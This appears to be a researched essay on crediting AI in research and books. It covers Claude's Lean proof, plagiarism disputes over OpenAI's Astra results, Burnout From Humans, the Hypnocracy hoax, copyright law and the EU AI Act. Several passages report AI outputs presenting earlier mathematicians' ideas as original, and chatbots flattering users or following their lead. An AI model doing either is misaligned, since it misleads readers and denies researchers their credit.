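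A checker confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement expresses the question mathematicians were asking. Anthropic acknowledges in its files that no machine checks whether the Lean statement matches the one in the paper. A separate document lists the differences, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras. For example, the Lean version obtains the operator through a weaker kind of limit, and one estimate contains a factor of two that is missing from the paper.

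These differences are minor, but a formal statement about the wrong kind of space would have made an old result look new. Per Enflo and Charles Read had already found counterexamples in the 1980s for Banach spaces, a broader class than Hilbert spaces. Go Check Yourself therefore traced each term back to its definition and confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert space. It also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and the proof no longer passed.

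This part of the job is easier when the statement already exists. When Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to compare the result with the statement in Mathlib, the shared library of Lean mathematics. This comparison only works for statements other people have already written and accepted. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean by AI, warns that people still need to check that the informal and formal statements match.

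People also have to explain the result. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations drawn up after more than 600 mathematicians and others replied to a survey, says the field expects authors to understand the argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Those who make a major advance usually also travel to give talks and answer questions. Claude's paper had no author who could travel, but within days the mathematician Cătălin Badea had posted a walkthrough of the construction on Hexagon, doing part of an author's work without being on the byline.

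Anthropic controls the files, so corrections depend on it. The audit found no errata or retractions as of December 6. A reader who finds an error in the written paper can contact a well-known company with a reputation to protect, which is more than Rachel So's disclosure statement offered, but the byline names no person who has promised to reply.

### When a correct proof omits its sources

Claude's paper acknowledges earlier work by a competitor, OpenAI. On November 5, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had published in October. That result concerned hyperinvariant subspaces, which must stay in place under every operator that commutes with the original one. Constructing an operator without hyperinvariant subspaces is a more modest goal, because such an operator can still have ordinary invariant subspaces. The acknowledgment shows that Claude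 kept the idea of building the operator from blocks but connected them differently.

Lean does not require such an acknowledgment, so a proof that uses someone else's idea without credit passes as easily as one that cites it. Missing credit was the subject of a dispute in August 2026. OpenAI had announced ten results from its model Astra in a paper of nearly 250 pages, and reported that the computation had cost only $2,000. Howlett reports in *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians who read the paper closely found that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas without proper credit.

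One result improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fit together in spaces of 1,000 dimensions or more. Its proof depends on an argument that Steven Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, but which the paper presented as original. Miller accuses OpenAI of effectively plagiarizing the work and says the pattern "points to research misconduct."

The other result showed that at least one group, in the algebraic sense, cannot be approximated in a certain way by simpler groups. The key step combined ideas from two papers of 2016 and 2019, both coauthored by Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. Thom still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary." Francesco Fournier-Facio, who studies groups at Cambridge, thinks OpenAI's mathematicians did their best to attribute the ideas in the paper itself, and he blames the publicity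 around it. The press release claimed the problems had "seen no progress on the main result" for at least ten years, which the two earlier papers contradict.

Miller's credit was missing from the proof, while Thom's was missing mainly from the announcement, which far more people read. OpenAI responded by making the press release's wording more accurate. That fixes Thom's case better than Miller's, because a corrected press release doesn't add Miller's name to the proof.

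Missing credit became an issue again in September, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) said nobody should forget Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa, who had worked on the problem for years. OpenAI corrected itself and recognized the Spanish researchers' contribution, according to RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026). In both months, people who knew the literature noticed the missing credit before the company gave it.

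András Juhász of Oxford, writing in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), doesn't excuse OpenAI but says that human mathematicians do the same thing more often than they like to admit. Some deliberately take an idea from a conversation. Others forget the conversation and later "rediscover" the idea, which Juhász compares to a model that has the conversation in its training data. OpenAI has officially denied that this happened with Navier–Stokes.

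On October 6 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts at once, according to MathHelm (2026), a forum that mathematicians set up to discuss such papers. If ten results kept specialists busy for days, 722 will take them a very long time. Forums can help spread the work, but volunteers still have to find out whose ideas a company has used.

### Three ways to record what an AI did

The operators behind Project Rachel and Claude's paper chose to put an AI on the byline. The Agents4Science conference, held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its first author, and AI systems also reviewed the submissions. This requirement removes the usual reason to hide AI use and gives researchers a collection of openly AI-led papers to study. But it also gives people who want to get in a reason to exaggerate what the AI did, and an organizer can't detect that from the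 order of the names. Listing an AI first gives it credit but doesn't show readers which human will deal with an error.

*AICID*, which proposes identifiers for AI authors, addresses that gap. Vidal and Monperrus, who wrote it, were both on the three-person team behind Project Rachel.

Under their scheme, each AI author would get a permanent number that links to a public record. The record would list the model and its version, the creation date and a human operator. The operator would have to log in with an ORCID, the identifier researchers already use, and authorize the registration. Journals could read the number automatically and reject or redirect the paper. An editor who found fabricated data would know whom to contact. A nonprofit would run the registry and settle disputes.

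The *PeerJ* editor could have used such a record to look up Rachel So and find the people behind the name. Anthropic would have had to say which model wrote its paper and name an individual who answers for it. But the scheme only covers operators who register, and those who pass off an AI as a human have reason not to. The link to a human may also be unreliable. ORCID accepts confirmation by email, and *AICID* notes that AI identities have managed to obtain identifiers on existing systems, so a registered AI's operator could also be fictitious. The number doesn't show what the AI contributed to a particular paper, and operators may keep the same one when they change models.

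Assigning credit by causal contribution means basing it on what the result depended on, which requires researchers to keep the logs that show this. *ProofForum* (Trombetti, 2026), which proposes a site where mathematicians check and attribute AI proofs, illustrates why a byline is too crude to show who did what. One person may choose the problem, write hundreds of prompts and select the final argument, while the AI generates the mathematics. A log could show whether the decisive idea came from a prompt or from the model. It would also give mathematicians a way to test a claim that an AI worked alone.

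A short disclosure can do some of this without a log. Kretschmer states that GPT-5.6 Sol helped him find examples, search for legal precedents, recall words and compile the bibliography of his essay, and that he wrote all the text himself. A summary like that leaves out too much for a long piece of AI research, but the full log may be too long to read. Anthropic says Claude produced 31 million tokens, or word fragments, for its earlier result related to the Riemann hypothesis. Someone would have to select the important parts, probably with the help of another AI. A company also may not want to publish the workings of an unreleased model.

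Even a complete log can't show which of the many papers in a model's training data led to a particular step. It can show only what happened during the work, such as Claude reading OpenAI's construction on November 5. If Astra had learned Miller's 2016 argument in training, the log might show the argument with no visible source, and only someone who knew the paper would recognize it.

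## A book with a declared AI coauthor: Burnout From Humans

*Burnout From Humans*, a short book released free online in January 2025, has two credited authors, Aiden Cinnamon Tea and Dorothy Ladybugboss. Aiden is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has given its own instructions. Dorothy is Vanessa Andreotti, then dean of education at the University of Victoria in Canada, who also publishes as Vanessa Machado de Oliveira. Readers can't check a book about how to live the way a mathematician can check Claude's proof, so they depend much more on who is speaking. Both credited names are invented, but a reader with a complaint can still go to Andreotti.

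### From editorial assistant to coauthor

Andreotti first used ChatGPT as an editorial assistant, according to the essay *The Wild Chatbot* (Dougald, 2025). Dougald is a friend who recorded the audiobook of her earlier *Hospicing Modernity*. Andreotti works in English, which is not her first language, and argued in University Affairs' *Washing machines and LLM AI* that language models could level the playing field in academia. Her working week fell from 65 hours to 45 over 18 months with the chatbot.

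As she was finishing her next book, *Outgrowing Modernity*, she asked the chatbot, as she often did, for ways to expand on a passage. It usually offered a range of directions, but this reply seemed far deeper to her. She read it as questioning the limits of modernity, her term for a way of life that treats nature and other people as resources. The exchange changed the course of the book, and she included a transcript in the final section. She and the chatbot then wrote *Burnout From Humans*.

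DailyGood, a website that promoted one of Andreotti's talks, says she had been retraining the bot for 18 months without realizing it. That is only loosely true, because chatting with a custom GPT doesn't retrain the underlying model, which responds to its instructions, any files the user has added and the earlier conversation. Andreotti later described a deliberate method, which Awakin's *Hospicing the House Of Modernity* (2025) summarizes. She asks the AI to map modernity in its own data and reasoning, find the edges of that map and what it erases, then extrapolate outward from the edges. She thinks an AI offered both reductionist and relational logic picks the relational kind because it is more logical.

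A simpler explanation is that chatbots tend to follow the lead of whoever is writing to them. Andreotti's daughter Giovanna recalled at an event in August 2025 that she had tried the same thing and found the answers "very black and white, very basic" (transcript in alysion42, *Outgrowing Modernity*). If the depth of the answers depended on who was typing, Andreotti deserves much of the credit for Aiden's text as well as her own.

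### Why the chatbot got a name

The persona developed within Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures (GTDF), an arts and research collective that Andreotti cofounded. Andreotti's *Entangled (“whole shebang”) Relationality in AI Kin-Machine Engagement* includes an introduction in the chatbot's voice that explains the name. The chatbot first chose Kai, which means "food" in Polynesian languages, but this raised concerns about cultural appropriation. It then chose Aiden, or "little fire." The collective gave Aiden the biography of a white, male, middle-class Stanford graduate who regularly takes small doses of psychedelic mushrooms. The caricature, which came from a podcast, was meant to acknowledge the biases built into the technology. Dougald says that Aiden in turn gave Andreotti the name Dorothy.

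The collective had a more serious reason for treating the chatbot as a participant. GTDF's *Yellow Silicon Circuit* draws on an essay by Indigenous scholars who urge people to treat AI as nonhuman kin, with respect and reciprocity, instead of as a servant. On this view, leaving Aiden off the cover would repeat the hierarchy the book opposes. GTDF also told Aiden about its ceremonies as they began and asked whether it wanted to contribute, and Aiden once responded with a prayer for technology.

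The collective also responds to Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with machines. She warns that "artificial intimacy" could accustom people to pleasant, affirming company and leave them less able to handle disagreement. GTDF first replies that the warning assumes human supremacy, but this misses the point because Turkle is worried about the effect on people, whatever the machine is. Its second, better reply is that chatbots reproduce transactional habits people already had and could be designed differently. But a warm character with a funny name could also make it easier to forget that the words come from a company's product.

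### What the book told its readers

GTDF's book announcement, *Burnout From Humans*, credits Dorothy Ladybugboss "with a generative intelligence that named itself Aiden Cinnamon Tea" and says the text is mostly from Aiden's perspective. A description shared on OEG Connect, a forum for open education, credits "an emergent intelligence and a human researcher." The plainest credit accompanies an excerpt, Andreotti's *Your Prompt Is Not My Emergency*, which calls Aiden "an AI bot" and gives Andreotti's name next to her alias, Dorothy Ladybugboss. The project's website lets visitors chat with Aiden and includes answers to expected questions in the voices of several team members, including both credited authors.

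This is a much better disclosure than Rachel So's. Readers learn that one author is an AI, and they can easily find out who runs it. *Hypnocracy*, by contrast, appeared under the name of a philosopher who did not exist. When educators set a conversation with Aiden as an assignment, DS106's *Experiment with Metarelational AI Prompting with Aiden Cinnamon Tea* also named Andreotti as the person who had trained Aiden.

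The first person is harder to interpret. In the excerpt, Aiden complains that people treat it as a "digital psychic, barista, and crisis hotline," and a few of the jokes include the word "metaphorically." Elsewhere Aiden says, without that qualifier, that it is beginning to assert its agency. Readers would take this as satire if Andreotti had written it alone in a robot's voice, but the AI credit makes it look like testimony, which nobody can check.

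The excerpt also warns that many AI systems simulate intimacy to hold people's attention, but presents Aiden as an exception because of Dorothy's training. The evidence for this is text from ChatGPT, one of the most widely used commercial chatbots. This doesn't make the book dishonest, but readers should judge such passages by what Andreotti can show about her method.

### Readers, friends and critics

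The collective had spent six months preparing for a public backlash, but GTDF's *AI storm signals* (2025), posted on February 7, reports that none came. In the first ten days, people downloaded the book 2,500 times and started more than 500 conversations with Aiden. GTDF sorted the people who responded into "righteous rejectionists," "uncritical enthusiasts" and the "quietly curious." The third label is flattering, and none obviously fits someone who understood the project and still thought it was a mistake.

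By August the collective was describing a much rougher reception. According to alysion42's transcript, Andreotti said that the range of reactions to her work on AI "almost broke my back." Giovanna recalled a "mini implosion" within the collective when the AI work began, and said that critics treated Andreotti, her mother, as the enemy and blamed her for all the sins of AI. Aiden, though credited as a coauthor, could not take any of the blame. In December 2025 Andreotti said she was stepping back from public work to heal and releasing Aiden "from public service," as Awakin reports.

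The reputation of the human coauthor, Andreotti, won over some readers. Dougald calls himself basically a Luddite and drafts his essays with pen and paper. He admits that he would have been disheartened if any other writer he knew had announced a book with an AI, but he trusted this one because he had learned so much from Andreotti. Corrigan (2025), in *Giving some very precise attention to AI*, also found her work compelling, though he expected to need a whole day to understand it.

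Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, was less impressed by the related bots that followed the book. In *MetaRelational AI*, Downes (2025) reports that a chat with one quickly revealed "a designed ChatGPT interface." He sympathized with the project's aims but asked its makers to write "with some regard for the reader." Under the published excerpt, one commenter posted a chatbot's opinion that Aiden was 30% "exhausted spiritual octopus." Another thought the text might help with a painful marriage. Some readers evidently take such a book as personal advice, even when its authors say they are offering questions, not answers.

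### GPT-3 answers life's questions

*What Makes Us Human* (2022) offers answers much more directly. It credits the poet Iain Thomas, the researcher Jasmine Wang and GPT-3, which Osmanovic Thunström had named as first author of a paper the same year. Thomas and Wang prompted GPT-3 with "humanity's most cherished works" and then asked it pressing questions about life, according to Metacast's *How AI Answers Life's Biggest Questions with Iain Thomas & Jasmine Wang*.

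Here the AI appears under its product name, with no biography and no claim to be burned out. The credit is more informative than Aiden's in that it tells readers which model generated the answers. But the book's appeal rests on the idea that the AI distilled the wisdom of many traditions, when the humans had already chosen which works it would draw on and what to ask, and a different selection could have produced different wisdom. If a passage misrepresents a tradition, readers can take it up with Thomas and Wang, who are also credited.

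### Novels by ChatGPT

Hundreds of less ambitious books on Amazon also credit an AI. For *Advertising with AI*, Hongisto (2025) searched the "Literature & Fiction" category for works published between December 2022 and February 2024 that listed ChatGPT as an author. The search returned 218 results. Hongisto closely read the sales pages of the 172 books in English, French or Finnish for the words and persuasive techniques used to describe their authorship.

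Only 12 of the 172 books named ChatGPT as the sole author, and the rest also listed a person or a pseudonym. One, a reworking of *Frankenstein*, listed Mary Shelley. About 70 of the sales pages discussed authorship, and most of those presented the book as "written by ChatGPT" or "entirely written by ChatGPT," leaving out the human named beside it.

Hongisto explains this as marketing, since an independent machine author is a novelty in a way that a person choosing among a chatbot's drafts is not. The descriptions attributed thoughts, eyes and a unique perspective on humanity to ChatGPT and compared it to famous writers. Hongisto considers the claim of sole AI authorship misleading, because somebody still had to choose the topic, write the prompts, select the responses and come up with a title. The author lists on most of these books were therefore more accurate than the advertising.

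Advertising AI authorship doesn't seem to have worked very well. Only 41 of the books had any ratings, 18 had reviews, and the most popular had 25 ratings. The median length was 61 pages, and the most common e-book price was $2.99, the lowest at which Amazon pays its top royalty rate of 70%. Sellers also advertised AI authorship less often as the novelty wore off. AI-generated books were appearing so fast that in September 2023 Amazon limited each author to three new titles a day. Hongisto infers that most such books do not name an AI. The study's search found only books that listed ChatGPT, so it can't show how the others describe their authors.

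### What an AI credit does in law

Printing an AI's name on a book cover does not make the AI an author under US copyright law. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested this by applying to register an image generated by a system he called the Creativity Machine. He listed the machine as sole author and himself as owner. The Copyright Office refused, and Thaler sued its head, Shira Perlmutter. He lost in the trial court in 2023 and on appeal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The appeal court's ruling therefore stands, but it is not a Supreme Court precedent.

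The appeals court based its decision on the text of the Copyright Act. Copyright belongs first to the author, so the author must be able to own property. An individual author's copyright usually lasts for their life plus 70 years, and a machine has no lifespan in that sense. The Act also refers to authors' heirs and signatures. For a book like *Burnout From Humans*, the most relevant provision covers joint works, whose authors must intend to merge their contributions into a whole. The court reasoned that machines cannot intend anything, so an AI cannot legally be a coauthor either.

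*Thaler v. Perlmutter* did not decide how much a human must contribute to a work for it to be copyrighted. Thaler had insisted that the machine made the image alone, and the court refused to consider his later argument that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The Copyright Office decides that question case by case, according to Jane Friedman, who covers the publishing industry and has written a guide to AI and copyright. The Office does not consider prompts alone enough, even if they are numerous and complex. A human can hold copyright in their own original expression, their creative changes to the AI's output, and their creative selection or arrangement of AI material. Using AI for research, outlines or editing does not affect an author's copyright in their own text.

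The Office's 2023 registration guidance explains how to apply this when filling in the form. Applicants name the human author and describe what that person created. They should not list the AI, or the company that supplies it, as an author merely because they used it. If the work contains more than a trivial amount of AI-generated material, they must briefly describe that material and exclude it from the claim. Applicants who fail to disclose it can lose the benefits of registration.

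Elisa Shupe, a retired US Army veteran, obtained limited copyright protection in 2024 for a novel she wrote with extensive help from ChatGPT. The US Copyright Office recognized her as the author of the "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the generated text. Friedman explains that others may not copy the book as a whole, but copyright does not protect the individual AI-generated sentences.

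If a novel in Hongisto's study really was "entirely written by ChatGPT," as its seller advertised, its text has no US copyright, and anyone accused of copying it could cite the advertisement in their defense.

### Who owns a book half written by a persona?

Suppose a retired nurse named Ana writes 20 essays about grief. She sets up an AI persona called Juniper and has it generate 60 letters in reply. She picks 20 letters, pairs each with an essay, and substantially rewrites five. The cover credits Ana and Juniper equally. US law, as the Copyright Office applies it, treats the parts of this book differently.

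| Part of the book | What US copyright protects | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's 20 essays | All of her original text | Ana |
| The 15 letters printed as generated | Nothing in the individual letters | Nobody |
| The five rewritten letters | Ana's creative changes, but not the generated wording that remains | Ana |
| The choice of 20 letters and their pairing with essays | The selection and arrangement, if it is creative enough | Ana |

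Juniper owns nothing. On the registration form, Ana would claim her essays, her revisions and the arrangement, and exclude the AI-generated text. A rival could then publish the 15 unedited letters as a pamphlet without her permission, but could not reprint the whole book. The chatbot company may promise in its terms that she owns the output, but a contract can't create a copyright the law doesn't recognize.

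*Burnout From Humans* credits Dorothy Ladybugboss and Aiden Cinnamon Tea. Dorothy Ladybugboss is Andreotti's pen name, and an author can use a pen name and keep her rights. Aiden Cinnamon Tea is an AI persona, so that name can't stand for a legal author. How much of the text Andreotti could claim depends on how much of Aiden's half she wrote or reworked, which the shared credit doesn't show.

Ana would still be liable for the letters if she lost ownership of them. If one of Juniper's letters defamed her former employer, the employer could sue her for publishing it, even though she had no copyright in any of it.

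The result could be different in Britain, where a work that a computer generates without a human author can still have copyright under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for the work's creation as its author. For Juniper's unedited letters, that would probably be Ana. The copyright lasts 50 years from the year the work was made and does not include the usual moral right to be named. The rule may not last, because in December 2024 the British government opened a consultation that included the option of abolishing it.

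### What Amazon asks and what buyers see

The content guidelines for Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP), Amazon's self-publishing service, set a different rule. Publishers must tell Amazon about AI-generated text, images or translations when they publish a book or republish an edited one. Content counts as AI-generated if an AI tool created it, even if a person edited it substantially afterward. It counts as AI-assisted, and needs no declaration, if a person created it and used AI to brainstorm, refine or correct it.

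Ana would therefore have to declare all of Juniper's letters, including the five in which she owns the copyright in her changes. She would not have to declare her own essays, even if a chatbot had polished every sentence. The two tests can give different results because Amazon's depends on who produced the first version, while the copyright test depends on whether the final version contains human expression.

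When Amazon introduced the requirement in September 2023, it did not show the answers to buyers, who had to rely on whatever the publisher chose to tell them. The declaration may still help Amazon manage its store. The books in Hongisto's study were easy to identify only because their sellers had put ChatGPT in the author field. Amazon does label books translated by Kindle Translate, its own AI translation service. Friedman says US copyright does not protect those translations, though the original books keep their protection.

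Amazon could use detection software to check for false declarations, but such software gives only probabilities. Friedman notes that some academic publishers use it on work under contract. As of early 2026, none of the five biggest US trade publishers had announced that it was screening manuscripts this way. Agents who ask writers about AI must also assume that the writers will answer honestly, which Friedman calls "a big assumption."

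### A mark for human authors

In January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark. It lets people say publicly that they wrote their own text, rather than asking those who use AI to admit it privately. Authors who register a book and sign an agreement may display the mark, and readers can look the book up in a public database. Authors may still use AI for research and for minor tasks such as checking spelling. *Burnout From Humans* could not qualify, and its authors presumably would not want it to.

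The Guild's mark creates better incentives than asking authors to confess AI use, because an honest author has no reason to hide. But the Guild relies on the author's word, and readers can't infer anything from a missing mark, since many human authors will never apply. Hongisto expects that readers may rely more on signs of quality such as a known publisher's name, which would hurt self-published writers who lack them. Hongisto also suggests a similar mark for AI-assisted books with literary ambitions. This would give their authors a reason to disclose AI use, though somebody would have to decide which books deserved the mark.

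## A book by a philosopher who did not exist: Hypnocracy

*Burnout From Humans* openly credited an AI as coauthor. In the same month, January 2025, the Italian publisher Tlon released *Hypnocracy: Trump, Musk, and the New Architecture of Reality* without disclosing that AI had helped write it. The book named its author as Jianwei Xun, an invented young philosopher from Hong Kong living in Berlin. Andrea Colamedici, a philosopher who cofounded Tlon, had written it with ChatGPT and Claude, but the book listed him only as its translator.

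"Hypnocracy" means a form of power that works by keeping people in something like a trance. Leaders and platforms produce so many competing stories that people lose any fixed point from which to judge them, so this power doesn't need to ban or repress anything. The book describes Donald Trump and Elon Musk as the "high priests" of this system.

### Xun's biography and his readers

In *Jianwei Xun, the supposed philosopher behind the hypnocracy theory, does not exist*, Limón (2025) of the Spanish newspaper El País quotes two biographies of Xun. The publisher's biography described him as a media theorist and *Hypnocracy* as his first book translated into Italian, which implied that he had written others. A profile on Academia.edu, a site where scholars share papers, listed studies at "Dublin University" and years of consulting for global institutions. According to an account from the Rotterdam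 School of Management, Xun also had a website and a fictitious literary agent, Sarah Horowitz, who dealt with journalists and publishers.

Colamedici later told the Argentine newspaper El Cronista that Xun was only a name, an empty container into which each reader projected something. He also said he had not invented a story for Xun, but the biographies contradict this.

Colamedici told La Nación (2025), another Argentine paper, that the first printing was 70 numbered copies. Three reprints followed within a month. Le Figaro interviewed Xun, and the French journal Le Grand Continent printed an essay by him. On February 14 a speaker introduced the idea of hypnocracy at a roundtable in Cannes on AI and democracy, and El País covered the discussion on March 26.

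At least one reader came close to the truth. In a favorable review from February, *Svegliarsi dall'Ipnocrazia*, Cimatti (2025) looked up the "Berlin experiment" described in one of the book's chapters. In it, a social scientist named Marcus Heidemann spreads a made-up story through German society about a book by Hiroshi Tanaka, an author he has also made up. Cimatti found no trace of the experiment or of either man. He decided that Xun was playing with his readers and warning them not to believe even his own theses, but he did not ask whether Xun existed.

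### How much the AI wrote

Colamedici says he began with reflections from his own earlier books and had long conversations with both chatbots, asking them mainly to attack his claims. He also set the two models against each other. He did this because he thinks chatbots normally flatter their users, which he considers the opposite of thinking. The word "hypnocracy" came out of these exchanges, and he says he can't tell whether he or a chatbot came up with it.

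Accounts of how the book was written vary. The El País headline called Xun "a product of AI." The Italian magazine MOW insists that Colamedici wrote a pamphlet and used AI to fix it up, and that its ideas had been familiar to Tlon's readers for years. In the Rotterdam account, Colamedici estimates that AI generated about 40% of the early drafts, which he then selected from, merged and refined. We can infer little about the finished book from that figure, since an editor can rewrite a generated draft completely or leave it almost alone. But by any of these accounts, Colamedici did far more than translate the book.

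The credit therefore misrepresented both the human's role and the AI's. Colamedici gave up credit for his own work, unlike a ghostwriter's client, who takes credit for someone else's. It was still easy to find someone to answer for the book, because the publisher and the "translator" were both real, and a journalist could find the author by continuing to ask them.

### Two versions of the exposure

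According to Limón, Sabina Minardi of the Italian magazine L'Espresso discovered who Xun was after trying several times to interview him. El Austral de Osorno's *Descubren que el autor del libro del año, 'Hipnocracia', no existe* (2025), a wire report from the Spanish agency EFE, adds that she had doubts about the writing. La Nación reports that Colamedici confessed to her when cornered. L'Espresso published the story in early April 2025.

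Colamedici, however, told El Cronista that he had scheduled the reveal himself and that Minardi had been "part of the game" since late December, before the book was in stores. On April 4 Le Grand Continent published an interview in which "Xun" explained that he was a "device" born of a dialogue between Colamedici and AI, according to the journal's *Vivons-nous à l'ère de l'hypnocratie ?* (2025). An interview in a second publication at almost the same time suggests that somebody coordinated the final step, but it doesn't show that anyone had agreed on it in December.

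A hoaxer who always meant to confess is easier to defend than one who confessed when a reporter caught him. But if Colamedici's version is right, the journalist's unmasking of the false philosopher was staged too, and people who read about it were still being deceived.

El País removed its March 26 article because the article had attributed the book's content to a philosopher who did not exist. Xun's website now introduced him as a "distributed philosophical entity" that had emerged in late 2024 from the interaction of human and artificial intelligence, and acknowledged that he had first appeared as a Hong Kong-born philosopher. It described the revelation as the moment when an experiment became "a genuine philosophical event," but did not mention L'Espresso. The site still listed contact details for booking Xun for interviews and events.

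New work has continued to appear under Xun's name, with disclosure. When an essay called *hypnocracy* by Xun (2025) appeared in Purple Magazine that fall, a note under the byline explained who had created the author. Colamedici then wrote a second Xun book, on thinking in prompts. By December 2026, mentioning the hoax had become the accepted way to introduce Colamedici. El Mostrador's *Hipnocracia* (2026) presents him to Chilean readers as the philosopher who invented an author to warn of AI's dangers.

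### Colamedici's defense

Colamedici argues that a book about manipulation can only describe it, and that readers who are told how a trick works tend to assume it would not have worked on them. He wanted readers to find out that they had been fooled. Disclosure on the cover would have made this impossible, so the concealment was part of the work, and it ended within three months. He says that people who read the book before April 4 had a different experience from those who read it now.

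He can add that the book was low-risk for a deception. *Hypnocracy* is a work of theory, which readers can judge by its arguments, and it was not going to lead anyone to take the wrong medicine. He started with 70 copies, and the untraceable Berlin experiment gave attentive readers a clue. He can also point to a long tradition. Lacroix (2025), introducing an interview with him in Philosophie magazine, *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts*, names Jorge Luis Borges, who reviewed books that did not exist, and the situationists, who staged provocations against consumer society. The book's origins impressed the magazine enough that it bought the French rights. MOW suggests thinking of Xun as a collective like Luther Blissett or Wu Ming, names that groups of Italian writers have shared.

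L'Espresso's own director, Emilio Carelli, asked whether AI involvement matters if the theses are right or have at least started a serious debate. Colamedici shares that view and says it would hurt him if people who had valued the ideas dismissed them because of where they came from. This is fair for the book's arguments, since an argument doesn't become invalid when its author turns out to be someone else.

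### What the critics object to

The hoax is a weaker demonstration than Colamedici suggests, because it would probably have worked without AI. Readers believed that Xun existed because a real publisher vouched for him, and people normally trust publishers about this. A commenter on Language Log's *Jianwei Xun*, a post by the China scholar Victor Mair, brought up a similar case that involved no chatbot. Three men wrote as Carmen Mola, supposedly a female Spanish novelist, and revealed themselves when they collected a literary prize in 2021. The Xun case does show that text written partly by a model could pass among philosophers and journalists. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) draws this conclusion and mentions one commentator, Gino Tocchetti, who did spot the AI's contribution.

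The people in the experiment had not volunteered for it either. El País withdrew an article, and academics who had cited Xun were left with a nonexistent author in their footnotes. Colamedici told El Cronista that he had been frightened when the project grew too big and had not wanted people to feel the pain of disappointment, but he could have spared some of them by confessing sooner.

Others think the philosophy was mainly good publicity. Jonathan Zittrain (2025), director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, called the book "a piece of performance art, or simply marketing," that used a pen name. The tiny first printing makes an initial commercial plan less likely. The second book under Xun's name looks more like branding, though by then readers knew Xun was invented.

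Capra (2026), a philosopher at Wuhan University, complains in *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* that the book promotes critical awareness "without having used any in its composition." That seems unfair if Colamedici really spent his time getting two chatbots to attack his ideas, and Capra offers no evidence that he didn't. Capra has better grounds for calling the case paradoxical, since Colamedici himself acknowledges the paradox that the book urges people to resist invented realities while being one itself.

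The choice of a Hong Kong identity is harder to defend. Colamedici says he thought about what it meant to create a person with a specific culture and tried to avoid stereotypes by making Xun a hybrid figure. He picked Hong Kong because it is a borderland, in the East but very Western, and he wanted an outside perspective that would make readers notice what they take for granted. But the perspective came from a publisher in Rome, so it was not an outside one.

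Cimatti's review shows how the false identity misled a careful reader. He found the book's thesis unoriginal and suggested that thinkers from the East may be in fashion because, coming from a different culture, they can innocently "discover" what the West has known for millennia and forgotten. He thought the epilogue showed most clearly that Xun came from a world without the Western split between mind and body, and so had less fear of mixing with the cosmos. He thus drew a false conclusion about Asian thought from a text by an Italian and two American chatbots. Others paid little attention to the identity. La Nación introduced Xun as Korean even while reporting that he did not exist.

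Another of Mair's commenters, Philip Anderson, distinguishes a false name from a fake identity. He sees no great harm in a woman taking a man's name to be taken seriously, as George Eliot did. But he argues that falsely suggesting a minority heritage is different because members of that minority may feel exploited. The objection is stronger for nonfiction, where readers use an author's background to decide how to judge a claim. Xun's interview and essay may also have taken space that editors would have given to a real philosopher from Hong Kong.

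Cooley (2025) argues in *Authored Intelligence* that the affair shows people find a false author more disturbing than the political manipulation the book describes. She asks why it matters who wrote the book when few people care who writes Google's search summaries. She draws part of her answer from the philosopher Michel Foucault, who saw an author's name as a way to organize texts and hold someone responsible for them. Google's name is on its search summaries, so people know which company to blame, but there was no real person behind Xun's name to hold responsible.

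### Did the book break EU law?

Limón reported that Colamedici violated the EU's AI Act by not disclosing his use of AI, and said the Act treats unlabeled AI text as a serious violation. Mair's post repeats the claim, the Rotterdam account describes the book as "running afoul" of the Act, and Cooley writes that it "apparently violated" European AI laws.

The claim is wrong because the labeling duty did not yet apply. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. The labeling rules in Article 50 apply from August 2, 2026, more than 18 months after *Hypnocracy* came out. In April 2025 the only rules in effect were some general provisions, a requirement that organizations make sure their staff understand the AI they use, and bans on a few practices such as social scoring. Limón cites the political agreement of December 2023 and the European Parliament's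 vote of March 2024, which may explain the mistake.

Article 50 might not have covered the book anyway. It requires developers, whom the Act calls providers, to make sure that the text, images, audio and video their systems generate carry a machine-readable mark. It requires those who use an AI system in their work, whom the Act calls deployers, to tell the public about two kinds of content.

The first is deepfakes. The Act defines them as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, a notice that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

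The other is AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. The exemption here is much broader, since deployers need not disclose anything if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Otherwise, they must clearly disclose the use of AI by the time readers first see the text. Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for a small company.

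EU lawmakers agreed in May 2026 to amend the Act. They postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems, but in Article 50 they extended only the deadline for developers to add machine-readable marks, giving companies with systems on the market before August 2, 2026, until December 2. They did not change the date for deepfakes and public-interest text.

The European Commission also asked independent experts to draft a voluntary code of practice on marking and labeling, which companies can sign to help show that they comply. The first draft, from December 2025, called for developers to combine several techniques, such as metadata and invisible watermarks, because no single mark is reliable enough. It proposed that publishers use a common icon, provisionally the letters "AI" or their local equivalent, and separate categories for fully AI-generated and AI-assisted content. Publishers who relied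 on the exemption for text would record who reviewed the text, who was responsible for it and when it was approved.

### The same book today

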